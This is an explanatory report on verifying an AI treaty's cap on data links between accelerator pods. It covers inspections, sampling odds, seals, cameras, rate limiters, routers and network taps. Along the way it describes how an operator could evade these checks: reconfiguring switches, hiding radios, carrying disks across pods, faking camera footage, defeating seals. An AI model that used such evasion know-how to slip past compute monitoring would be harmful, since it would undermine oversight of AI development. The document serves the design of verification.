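The count establishes how many accelerators are in a pod's racks. The cables determine whether those accelerators form a whole pod or part of a larger one, so tracing them helps verify both the pod size and the closed boundary. Every network port on every machine should either be empty or hold a cable that runs to the location shown on the network map. If a pod of 128 accelerators has one fast port per accelerator, as the JUPITER supercomputer does, and one management port for each of 16 servers, inspectors have 144 cable ends to check. 150 such pods have 21,600.

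The layout of the hall can considerably reduce inspection work, and a rule about layout might save more time than a larger staff would. If each pod stands in its own cage with clear space around it, inspectors can concentrate on what leaves the cage, which should be power, cooling and the declared data links. If pods share racks and cable trays, inspectors have to trace individual fibres through thick bundles, and a single pair of fibres can carry far more data than any proposed cap allows.

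Inspectors also identify the equipment on the declared link. Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s is easier to inspect than Scher and Thiergart's far lower cap, though it is worse at preventing training. An ordinary one-gigabit network port can carry at most 125 MB/s, so if a pod's only external connection is a port that cannot physically run faster, identifying the port is enough to confirm the cap. Many ports can run at several speeds, so the inspector needs to know the model as well as the current setting. Scher and Thiergart's cap rules out standard Ethernet and needs special equipment, whose speed an inspector can't judge by eye.

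### Opening servers

Inspectors can't find a radio, or an extra network card hidden inside a machine, by tracing cables. They therefore ask the operator to shut down a sample of servers, open them, and compare the parts with those in a reference machine. This helps verify that the boundary is closed, and it can also correct the accelerator count if someone has installed more than the inventory lists.

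Scher and Thiergart worry about hidden radios partly because researchers have trained a model with a billion weights over links of 62.5 MB/s, which is 500 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart propose. The model was far smaller than those a treaty would be concerned with, but they expect that further optimisation is possible.

An inspector who takes the lid off a server can see a wireless module but not a change inside a chip. The strictest of the four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore includes destructive testing of hardware samples, though the paper describes the highest levels as not yet feasible.

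An operator that doesn't want inspectors on site may prefer to send hardware out. Shavit suggests taking sampled chips to a neutral site. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a specified chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. These methods work for chips and would work for whole servers, but they can't replace a visit for checking connections, because a server has to be disconnected before it is shipped.

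### Trying to break the cap

In an active test, inspectors choose two pods, run a program that sends data from one to the other as fast as the network allows, and record how fast it arrives. If the rule averages traffic over 60 seconds, the test has to last several minutes so that a single burst doesn't decide the result. The inspectors repeat the test over the management network. They can also unplug the declared links and run it again. If data still gets through, the pods have another connection.

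This is the only step that directly tests the capped traffic. A measured rate above the cap proves a violation, but a lower rate shows only that the tested paths were slow that day. The test would miss a hidden path that the operator had switched off for the visit. Inspectors also cannot test every pair of pods, because 1,000 pods form 499,500 pairs. They could test each sampled pod against one machine outside that pod, but would miss a private link between two pods.

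### Separation by cable and separation by software

Whether the inspection result still holds a week later depends on how the pods were kept apart. They may be physically separated, with no cable between them or only a slow one, or they may be separated by switch settings. Data centres normally connect many machines to shared switches, and each switch's settings determine which ports may exchange data and how fast. Cloud companies rely on such settings to keep customers apart on the same equipment.

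An operator could connect eight pods to one fast switch and configure the switch to block all traffic between them. An active test would correctly find no connection, but an engineer could then remotely restore full speed in seconds without moving a cable. The optical circuit switches in Google's TPU clusters are even more flexible. They redirect light from one fibre to another on a software command, so even the pattern of physical links can change while every cable stays in place.

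Cable tracing is still useful on a site with configurable switches if inspectors use it to work out the most the network could carry under its most permissive settings. If that maximum is below the cap, the operator would have to do physical work on the site to break the rule. If it is above the cap, inspectors have confirmed only the current settings and need other equipment to detect changes. A strict rule would therefore count any path through a shared fast switch as a fast link, however the operator had configured it.

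Operators would not welcome physically separating pods, because shared switches let them move machines between jobs and work around failures. A pod under a tight bandwidth cap also needs a fast connection occasionally to load a model. Scher and Thiergart's switch with a slow and a fast position is a compromise, since the separation is physical but someone can end it in a moment. They mention that technicians could plug and unplug cables instead, but doubt that this would be a good long-term solution. The slowness of recabling would help inspectors, though. If reconnecting the pods takes a crew two days, an inspector could arrive while the work is under way.

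### How many pods to inspect

Inspectors cannot examine every pod this closely. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 a year, checking all 19,200 chips in 150 pods would keep about 19 inspectors busy for a year. Inspectors therefore have to sample the pods, and usually the servers within each sampled pod.

Suppose a site has N pods, the operator has altered k of them, and the inspectors choose n at random. C(N, n) stands for the number of different samples of n pods that they could draw, and C(N−k, n) for the number of samples that contain no altered pod. The probability that at least one altered pod is in the sample is

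P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

Inspectors who sample 150 of 1,000 pods have about a 96% chance of including at least one of 20 altered pods. If the operator has altered only one, the chance is 15%, the share of pods sampled. They would need to inspect 900 pods to have a 90% chance of including that one.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered pod they examine. If the alteration is in only one of a pod's 16 servers and the inspectors open eight, they will miss it half the time. Each altered pod then has a 7.5% chance of being detected (15% × 50%), the chance that all 20 go undetected is about 21%, and the detection probability falls from 96% to about 79%.

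| Altered pods out of 1,000 | Detection if inspectors always recognise an alteration | Detection if they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 28% | 14% |
| 5 | 56% | 32% |
| 10 | 80% | 54% |
| 20 | 96% | 79% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread violations but poor at finding isolated ones. A single altered pod, however, is of little use unless it is connected to another pod or to an undeclared machine. Two joined pods of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's ceiling, in about six weeks, and a single sample of 150 would find them at most 28% of the time. To perform 10^26 operations in three months, an operator would have to join about 100 pods, and the inspectors would almost certainly notice. Sampling thus protects best against the largest training runs, which are presumably the ones a treaty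 partner fears most.

Repeated visits help inspectors detect small violations that last. If inspectors draw a new sample of 150 every month, they have an 86% chance of reaching a single permanently altered pod within a year. If they fail to recognise half of all alterations, the chance of detecting it falls to 61%. Even that figure assumes an independent chance of recognition on each visit, whereas inspectors who don't know what a particular alteration looks like will miss it every time. During a three-month training run, inspectors would draw only three samples, which gives them a 39% chance of detecting the pod even with perfect recognition.

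Shavit makes a similar calculation for chips. His method requires 771 chip samples a year to have a 90% probability of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, given a stock of 100,000 chips. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, around 3 × 10^23 operations, requires 24,300. He estimated that catching a 10^25 run anywhere in the world would take 232,000 samples a year and 232 inspectors, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the staff needed if his other assumptions held.

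In Shavit's proposal, inspectors would read a log of past activity from each chip, using firmware that chipmakers would first have to supply. Cables have no such log, so inspectors can see where they run today but not where they ran last month. Visits alone therefore provide little evidence that the cabling stayed the same between inspections.

### Scheduled, surprise, challenge and resident inspections

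Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. Five include limits on bandwidth or latency, and four of those five also include both kinds of inspection. Arms control offers decades of experience with such inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers arms control a fair comparison for AI because both fields involve secrets, capable adversaries and national inventories of dual-use items. However, it expects states to accept only less costly verification for AI as long as they give AI security a low priority.

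Routine inspections take place at agreed times. They suit the slow work of mapping a site and correcting its inventory, but they catch carelessness better than fraud because the operator can hide evidence beforehand. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the IAEA's work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, an average of between two and three per facility.

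Random short-notice inspections give the host less time to hide violations. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed each side 20 inspections a year for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, allowed 18 a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted the warheads on it. Such small samples made sense partly because missiles are large and slow to move, and because the host had to stop moving treaty-limited weapons in or out of a base once it knew the inspectors had chosen it.

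A challenge inspection follows an accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to make formal challenges when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual readings from monitoring equipment trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This seems wise for an interconnect limit, provided the readings are reliable enough that false alarms don't cause frequent inspections.

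Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk as resident inspectors for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, were identical from the outside, so verification had to rely on physical measurement. It argues that no comparable measurement exists for harmful outcomes from AI. An interconnect limit partly avoids this difficulty, since both sides can physically measure the rate at which data passes between two pods.

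Resident inspectors at a data centre could watch deliveries for undeclared accelerators, walk the halls at odd hours, and repeat the active test on a different pair of pods each day. But a network card fits in a coat pocket, so it is much harder to catch at the gate than a missile, which needs a truck. Thirty inspectors at the gate would therefore be much better at verifying the number of accelerators than at verifying that the boundary is closed.

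Inspectors of hardware and cabling may be easier to hire than other AI inspectors, because network technicians can trace cables and test links. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Network technicians should cost much less than those engineers. The number of sites could be a bigger problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with little loss. If so, inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add that states may see inspections as an intrusion on their sovereignty.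 Having more sites to inspect is unlikely to make states more willing to accept them.

Arms control also shows the risk of relying on inspections of declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to assess each state as a whole, using many kinds of information.

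The comparison is weakest on timing. Twelve hours' notice is far too short to clean up a forbidden process at a chemical plant, but an operator that keeps its pods apart with switch settings can restore the declared arrangement in the ten minutes that an unannounced team spends at reception. Short notice works only when it is shorter than the time the operator needs to do that, so surprise visits are worth much more on sites where the pods are physically separated. On other sites, the inspectorate would need a freeze on network settings from the moment it announces a visit, equivalent to New START's ban on moving weapons. To enforce the freeze, it would need a record of those settings that the operator cannot edit.

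## Seals, cameras and enclosures between inspections

After inspectors leave a data centre, a technician can add a cable and remove it before they return. To account for the time between visits, the verifier has to keep people away from the connections or have a record of everyone who touched them.

The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear stores between inspections. Its inspectors count the contents of a container, close it, seal it and point a camera at it. If the seal and the pictures show no disturbance at the next visit, the inspectors can rely on the old count. This is a good model for data centres, except that nuclear containers can stay shut for years, while servers constantly need repairs.

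### Seals

A tamper-evident seal shows if someone has opened a door, but doesn't stop them from doing so. In a data centre, inspectors could seal cage doors, server lids, unused network ports and the covers of cable trays. They would photograph each seal and record its number and position.

The operator must not be able to replace a broken seal with a copy, so each seal needs a feature that is very hard to reproduce. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Staff photograph the random scratches inside the cap before issuing it. An inspector later brings the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. Inspectors can check fibre-optic seals on site, because the cut ends of the fibres form a unique pattern of light. Electronic seals send light through a loop of fibre and log the time whenever someone opens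 the loop.

That log is a large advantage for a data centre. A metal seal shows only that someone has opened the door since the last visit. If the 1,024 accelerators in the hall described earlier were H100s and the operator joined its eight pods, they could perform 10^24 operations in about 11 days, so a monthly check might find the broken seals only after the training run had ended.

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined more than 200 commercial and government seal designs in the 1990s and 2000s and reported that it could defeat all of them, usually quickly and with simple tools. Many of the weaknesses had cheap remedies, such as better training for the people who examined the seals. Seals are therefore reliable only if they are inspected carefully, and hurried inspectors with thousands to check will do it badly.

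The number of seals depends on where they go. A site with 10,000 accelerators has about 78 pods of 128. Sealing every cable end, at 144 per pod, would take more than 11,000 seals, while sealing two doors on each pod's cage would take 156. Inspectors could check 156 seals on every visit, but with the doors sealed, each repair would break the seal on a whole pod.

Scher and Thiergart's switch, which has a fast and a slow position, is especially hard to seal. If every pod used the fast position once every 48 hours to load models, the site would have more than 14,000 authorised openings a year. An electronic seal or a camera could log each opening, but replacing a metal seal that often would be impractical.

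Seals do not reveal a change in switch settings, a radio that was already inside the server when it was sealed, or a cable that enters where there is no seal.

### Cameras

A camera can show who opened a door and what they did. Avellar and Grunewald cite two precedents for permanent cameras. The IAEA's current surveillance system keeps its cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and United Nations inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at Iraqi missile-engine test stands.

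Cameras at nuclear sites can take pictures at intervals, because moving a heavy container takes much longer than the gap between two pictures. Plugging in a cable takes seconds, so a data centre needs continuous video, or at least recording that starts whenever someone enters the aisle. Software could pick out the periods when people were present, and a reviewer would compare those with the repair log. Reviewers have to do this before the recorder overwrites old footage. Inspectors still have to visit to check the camera housings and that nothing blocks the view.

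The operator controls the building, so it might feed the verifier false footage. Avellar and Grunewald consider video generated by AI in real time a significant threat. They recommend cameras with a cryptographic identity stored in the hardware, so that the verifier can tell which device produced the footage. They also recommend encrypting the video stream and keeping it under the auditor's control. Each camera should be in view of another, which would record any interference with it. They suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use in a system called a laser curtain to detect movement across an invisible perimeter. An operator would then have to fake two different kinds of measurement at the same time.

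Avellar and Grunewald note that IAEA-grade cameras are not commercially available. They found an off-the-shelf camera with secure hardware and digital certificates but couldn't confirm that it adds the time and location to its footage.

Even genuine footage can't show what is under the floor or inside a server, and a technician may block the view of an important port. Open cable trays and ports that all face the same aisle would probably help more than a better lens.

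### Cages and sensor-lined enclosures

A locked cage keeps people away from a whole pod. A smaller enclosure can protect one server or accelerator and may have sensors in its walls that log any attempt to cut or open it. The verifier reads the log electronically, and inspectors examine some of the enclosures in person. Baker and colleagues suggest routinely inspecting a random sample.

Some designs go further and disable the chip when they detect tampering. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for secure monitoring hardware attached to accelerators, verification needs only an enclosure that reveals tampering. Disabling the chip is necessary only if the verifier also wants to control how the operator uses it afterwards. An interconnect limit can therefore be verified without this feature, which avoids the risk that a clumsy repair destroys an expensive server.

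An enclosure mainly has to show that no extra cables enter it. It needs openings for power, cooling and the declared data links, and inspectors should concentrate on those openings. The enclosure cannot show whether traffic on a declared link is within the cap, or whether someone has changed the software inside.

The company TamperSec develops enclosures meant to prevent even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h. This is the company's account of its own product, not a test result. According to an abstract for a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, tamper-evident enclosures have limits against adversaries with unlimited time to study and manipulate the hardware. An operator under a treaty may have years to do this.

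In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya (2026) accepts that a state could secretly rehearse attacks on replicas of the verifier's equipment, and would therefore never rely on seals or similar devices alone. But a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to get past every layer of protection each time, and a single failure exposes it. Layering is less effective if the layers are alike, because a method that has worked on one seal will probably work on others of the same type.

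### Doors and loading bays

Portal monitoring covers everything that enters or leaves the building. The site would have as few entrances as possible, with cameras, scanners for bags and crates, and a reader for serial numbers at the loading bay. Each delivery and removal would be recorded in a log, which inspectors would compare with the inventory. They could do this weekly when few deliveries or removals were taking place, but would have to do it daily while the operator was installing new racks.

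Monitoring between inspections mainly supports the accelerator count. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips once, then installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The monitoring also has to cover chips that arrive. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring the outer perimeter, who enters the data centre and which devices they handle inside. Sensors installed by the verifier would detect suspicious radio or acoustic signals and transmit only an alarm.

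Scanners at the gate can't detect anything moved between pods inside the building, including storage disks. A disk carried across an aisle takes data over the pod boundary without using any link. Moving one eight-terabyte disk a day transfers an average of about 93 MB/s, more than 700 times Scher and Thiergart's cap. A bandwidth rule therefore needs a matching rule that any disk leaving a pod goes to a locked store or a shredder.

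### How often servers need repair

Published failure rates vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, which covers only accelerators and no other server parts. At that rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators would replace 45 a year.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, counts far more. It records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators, equivalent to about 2,200 a year for 10,000 accelerators. Ten of the 17 had error codes whose listed remedy is a restart or reset, which normally requires no physical access. The other seven, such as servers that had become slow or unreachable, are equivalent to about 920 a year for 10,000 accelerators. The report also cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up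 to 16,384 accelerators.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping inference running after hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of hardware fails each month and that many failures need repair by the vendor. If those are percentages of servers, a site with 1,250 eight-accelerator servers would have 300 to 750 failures a year.

| Source of the rate | What it counts | Events a year for 10,000 accelerators |
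|---|---|---|
| Avellar and Grunewald | Accelerators replaced | 45 |
| *ReviveMoE*, citing IBM | Hardware failures, if the rate is per server | 300 to 750 |
| Lablup, excluding failures with a restart or reset as the remedy | Slow, unreachable and similar cases | 920 |
| Lablup, citing Meta | Interruptions to a training run | 1,700 |
| Lablup, all cases | Recorded failures | 2,200 |

A verifier might reasonably plan for 300 to 900 openings a year, or about one or two a day. With one cage per pod, technicians would open each cage four to twelve times a year, so few cage seals would last more than about three months.

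The estimate is probably low for network cards and optical cables, the parts that matter most. Lablup's count excludes their faults because the accelerator's software doesn't report them. These faults make up 6.6% of the total in a failure breakdown from ByteDance that Lablup reproduces. A technician who fixes one has a legitimate reason to handle the connections that the verifier wants nobody to touch.

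Repairs are also concentrated on a few servers. In Lablup's data, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Repeated work on the same server is therefore normal and not in itself a sign of cheating.

### Replacing a server under seal

Suppose a site has sealed cages, sealed server lids, cameras and a resident inspector, and a server in one of its 78 pods stops responding. A replacement might go as follows.

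1. The operator tries a remote restart. When that fails, it sends the verifier a request with the server's location, the serial numbers of its eight accelerators, the seals it needs to break and the planned time.
2. The inspector takes a spare server from a sealed store. Colleagues have already opened it and compared it with a reference machine.
3. The inspector authenticates the seals on the cage before anyone cuts them. If someone had already tampered with a seal, the repair would destroy the evidence.
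4. While the inspector and the cameras watch, a technician disconnects the server's nine data cables, installs the spare and connects the cables to the ports shown on the network map.
5. The new accelerators confirm their identity by attestation. The inspector traces the nine cables, looks for any others and tests whether data can leave the pod faster than the cap allows.
6. The inspector fits and photographs new seals, then enters the old and new serial numbers in the inventory.
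7. The failed server goes to a locked holding area with its disks and stays on the inventory.

If each replacement took an inspector two hours, 300 to 900 replacements a year would take 600 to 1,800 hours, at most about one full-time job. Having an inspector available at any hour would take about five people. The site could avoid most of that staffing by saving repairs for a weekly appointment. Servers would then wait half a week longer on average, which would leave three to nine more idle at any time, less than 1% of the site's servers.

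That delay looks small compared with normal downtime. *InfiniteHBD* (2025), a proposal for a new data-centre network, reports that in a cluster with 2,880 accelerators, an average of 3.83% of the eight-accelerator servers were faulty at any given time. If faults are independent, 46% of pods with 16 servers would contain at least one faulty server at any time. But one failed server can stop a model that runs across the whole pod. An operator could keep a connected spare in each cage, but the spare would count towards the pod limit. *ReviveMoE* argues for recovery methods that don't depend on hardware returning quickly, which would make weekly repairs easier to accept.

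In a cooperative audit, staff could do the work on live video instead. Avellar and Grunewald describe walkthroughs in which an auditor tells an employee with a camera where to go, asks for particular racks or servers to be opened, and has the employee hold up a code to show that the video is live. They rate this method's effectiveness as medium and that of in-person visits as high.

Because enclosures are opened so often for legitimate reasons, a broken seal by itself is weak evidence of a violation. The verifier has to look for openings without a matching repair and for repairs that went beyond the request. The second kind is much harder to find and is the main reason to have someone watch the repairs.

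### How ready these measures are

The simplest measures are the most mature. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states gave them access, and they rate monitoring perimeters and entrances as highly feasible within two years. But Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem. Cankaya doubts that any device will give full assurance against a highly capable adversary in the near future, if ever, so he assumes that cameras, sensors or even vetted guards will watch the equipment for as long as it operates.

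Installation is also a weak point, because a seal fitted over a badly installed device preserves the mistake. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress report in which the engineering firm Amodo grades both physical security and the checking of installed network taps as "not on track". Lucid stands to benefit from that finding because it is seeking to fill the gap, but it also describes installation checks as one of the hardest parts of scaling up its own design.

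Lucid plans to install its equipment on two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute that runs real work on its clusters. Over 18 months, an independent team at the institute will try to defeat the system, including by physical tampering, and the results will be published even if they are unfavourable. The trial should provide evidence that the field badly lacks, though less about maintenance, because at the rates estimated above, 16 accelerators would need only one or two repairs during the project.

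## Devices that cap or record traffic at the pod boundary

Seals and inspections can show that a pod has only one link to the outside, but not what travels along it, so the verifier also needs some control over the link itself. The options range from a slow cable with no device attached, which reveals nothing about the operator's work, to a recorder whose entries the verifier checks by repeating part of the work.

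### Removing the fast cables

The least intrusive option is to remove the fast cables and leave a link whose hardware cannot exceed the cap. Requests and answers still pass through, and the verifier receives no data. The verifier relies entirely on inspectors for evidence of the pod size, the closed boundary and the capped traffic, and on seals and cameras for evidence that these conditions persist. Neither party has to trust a device built by the other.

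A fixed slow port, however, has the same speed in both directions at all times, so it can't let a model in quickly while limiting outbound traffic.

### Rate limiters

A rate limiter holds traffic below a set rate. Networks divide data into small pieces called packets. Most limiters add credit at the rate of the cap, say 125 megabytes every second, and deduct the size of each packet they pass on. When the credit runs out, the limiter either queues packets or discards them, in which case the sender has to try again. The limiter can save credit only up to a maximum, which determines the largest burst it will pass.

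Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that the operator can encrypt everything that passes through the limiter, because the limiter needs only the size of each packet. The verifier receives at most a running total of bytes. The limiter supports only the claim that traffic is capped, but it supports that claim better than a software counter on the operator's own servers, because it stops excess traffic instead of just reporting it. It doesn't distinguish between kinds of traffic, so compressed gradients that stay under the cap pass through as easily as a chatbot's answers.

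The limiter also counts the packaging around each answer. Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that 256 accelerators serving DeepSeek's models would write 385,000 tokens per second. A token takes up only a few bytes, but services that show answers word by word commonly send each one in a message of about 250 bytes. At that size, the accelerators would send 96 MB/s, nearly 400 times what Scher and Thiergart's cap would allow two pods of 128. Under a cap that tight, the operator would have to add the packaging outside the pod. Lucid Computing's cap would allow the operator to add it inside, since the 100,000 tokens per second that Lucid expects a pod to write would take up about 25 MB/s.

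The engineering firm Amodo built a prototype hardware limiter in 2026, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, using data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and memory. A DPU can enforce a limit without the server's main processor, so an operator who controls the server's software doesn't automatically control the limiter, provided the server can't reconfigure the card. The prototype limits bandwidth at the level of the tray, a server unit that slides into a rack. A pod with several trays would need several limiters, and the rule would have to cap their combined traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard the prototype's success as further evidence that interconnect limits are workable. It is evidence that the hardware can enforce a limit, but enforcing one against an operator who wants to break it is much harder.

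Under its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for its more capable models, Anthropic caps outgoing traffic to guard against theft of model weights. This suggests that a large commercial service can tolerate a limit on what leaves its machines. But Anthropic chose the limit and can presumably raise it when business requires, whereas a treaty cap would have to hold even if the company's own engineers tried to get around it. The two purposes can also require different limits. A cap as loose as Lucid's would let all of Llama 3.1 405B leave a pod in less than two hours, so it would do little to stop a thief.

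### A router that picks pods at random

A limiter restricts how much data leaves a pod but not where it goes. Under a loose cap, an operator could pass training data from one pod to another. Lucid Computing therefore combines its limiters with a router that assigns each incoming request to a pod at random. Pods have no direct links to each other and accept only what the router sends them. Their replies go back to whoever made the request.

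The router is meant to obstruct pipeline parallelism, which requires each pod to send its results to the pod holding the model's next layers. In Lucid's example of a secretly trained model with 60 trillion weights, a pod has room for about a 36th of what training requires. Results leaving one pod are useful to only about one pod in 36, and the router sends them to a random pod. Only about 100 tokens' worth of activations per second would reach a pod that could use them, compared with nearly 4,000 over a direct link under the same cap. The misdirected data would also use up the other pods' incoming allowance.

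An operator that could choose which pods are behind which router could undo most of the randomness, so Lucid proposes that the auditor assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After each reshuffle, an operator that was cheating would have to move 14 to 30 terabytes per pod to restore its arrangement, which would take 30 to 70 hours at the capped rate. The protection also requires many pods behind each router, and Lucid assumes at least 100.

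Random assignment would reduce performance for honest operators too. Services usually send a follow-up question to the machine that handled the previous one, because that machine still has the conversation in memory. With random assignment, the next pod has to process the whole conversation again. Random assignment can also send a request to a pod that is already busy. Lucid suggests letting an overloaded pod drop out of the pool for perhaps ten seconds, but only a limited number of pods could do so at once, because cheaters could otherwise use the pauses to steer traffic. It says the effect on performance needs more research.

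Developers would lose other conveniences. Lucid expects little trouble for ordinary text generation but much more for teams that debug interactively, install software on the fly, connect models directly to databases, or fine-tune models on the same machines that serve them. Some of that work could move outside the pods.

Nobody has built or tested this company's design, and the arithmetic about routing comes from the same AI-generated appendix as Lucid's bandwidth estimates. The basic reasoning about random delivery is easy to follow and looks right to a first approximation, but experiments are needed to show how a real service would perform behind such a router.

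### Taps that record fingerprints

A network tap copies traffic as it passes. In most designs, it sends the verifier only fingerprints of the copy, because no operator would agree to send the full copy, which would contain customers' conversations and possibly the model.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, and with a good formula nobody can recover unknown data from its hash or find a second piece of data with the same hash. The tap computes a hash for each piece of traffic, adds the time and signs the entry. The verifier stores the entry, and the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks what an entry refers to, the operator has to produce data with that hash, so it can't substitute more innocent-looking data.

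Hashes need to be long enough to avoid accidental matches. A link of 400 gigabits per second (50,000 MB/s) can carry 595 million packets a second if they are as small as the network allows. At that rate, two different packets would be expected to share a 64-bit hash after about nine seconds, and a 128-bit hash after over 1,000 years.

On their own, fingerprints support the claims of capped traffic and continuity. If the tap also records sizes, the log shows how much data crossed the link and when, and a gap in the entries shows that the tap stopped working. Fingerprints don't show whether the data was text or gradients. A tap that only copies traffic doesn't slow it, so a verifier relying on taps alone would learn of a violation only after it happened.

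Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of bench tests separate from the firm's rate limiter, measured whether ordinary hardware could fingerprint traffic on a 400-gigabit link as fast as it arrived. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were a realistic 1,500 bytes or larger and it used one of the faster formulas. No formula kept up with 64-byte packets, the smallest size. A DPU did worse than the server. Its built-in encryption engine levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second because every packet had to travel to and from the card's memory, and its 16 small processor cores were also too slow. Amodo concludes that putting a server on every link would be impractical at a site with more than 10,000 links, and that such a site would probably need custom chips or field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure.

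These results are less discouraging for an interconnect limit, because the DPU that failed Amodo's test still managed about 20,000 MB/s, while a pod boundary under Lucid's cap carries at most 125 MB/s. A tap only has to keep up with the link it records, so putting a limiter in front of the tap removes most of the engineering problem. The tap would still have to handle high speeds during the brief window for loading a model, if the rule allows one.

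The choice of formula matters more. The fastest formulas in Amodo's tests, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key, and their fingerprints are reliable evidence only while the operator doesn't know that key. But an operator that wants to check what a tap is sending to the verifier needs the key to recompute the fingerprints. BLAKE3, the only formula tested that is secure without a key, was the slowest and reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets. It is still fast enough for the verifier to use on a capped link.

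### Why fibre is easier to tap than copper

Optical fibre carries data as light, and a glass splitter can divert 5% or 10% of the light to a tap while the rest continues to its destination. The splitter needs no power and runs no software. It can't delay or change the traffic, and if the tap behind it breaks, the link keeps working.

At the speeds that AI racks use, electrical signals in copper cables arrive so faint and distorted that the receiving chip has to reconstruct them, and connecting a second receiver to the wire would distort them further. A tap on a fast copper link therefore has to receive the whole signal and transmit it again. Cankaya estimates that this adds a delay of about 60 billionths of a second per device, which is significant on links where accelerators work almost as one machine. Alternatively, the switch maker could build a copying function into its chips. Either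 approach needs a supplier's cooperation and, Cankaya estimates, at least a year before manufacturing can begin.

Some fibre links are also hard to fit with a splitter. Every optical link can lose only a limited amount of light before errors appear, and the splitter uses up part of that margin. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres showing that some links already receive much less light than others, so diverting even 10% across a whole site would cause more failures. Short links inside a data centre often use multimode fibre, a cheaper type that has too little margin for a splitter in ordinary installations. Google's TPU clusters send light both ways through a single fibre and lose much of the margin in their optical switches. Cankaya expects the industry to move towards single-mode fibre, which is easier to split.

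A verifier can still tap a slow pod boundary. The operator can install suitable fibre on the few links that cross it, and a device that receives and retransmits the traffic there adds a delay of only a few millionths of a second, which makes no difference to a person waiting for an answer. Copper is a problem for verifiers who also want to know what happens inside the pod.

### What a tap records at each level, and what it costs

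A tap records only the traffic that reaches its position in the network. A tap on the cables leaving the building records users' requests and the replies, but it would miss any gradients that two pods in the same hall could exchange. Taps on every link between pods would record those gradients but not the data passing among accelerators in the same pod.

Large pods make the second gap serious. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 TPUs, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one without sending any traffic through a tap on the links between pods. Nvidia's copper-wired racks hold 72 accelerators today, and Cankaya expects designs that join 576. A tap at the boundary reveals less as pods get larger, so the verifier still needs inspectors to confirm the pod size.

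Cankaya estimates the price of taps at each level as a share of the cost of building the whole data centre. The estimates cover the equipment and assume that taps on the links between accelerators sample traffic at random instead of recording all of it.

| Position of the taps | Traffic recorded | Traffic not recorded | Share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links leaving the building | Users' requests, answers, remote management | All traffic between machines inside | Under 0.01% |
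| Links to storage | Models loaded, training data read, copies of models saved | Direct traffic between accelerators | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Fibre between blocks of 256 accelerators | Samples of gradients and other exchanges between blocks | All traffic within a block | About 0.2% |
| Fibre within a block | Samples of exchanges between servers or racks | Traffic on copper links within a server or rack | Up to 1.5% |

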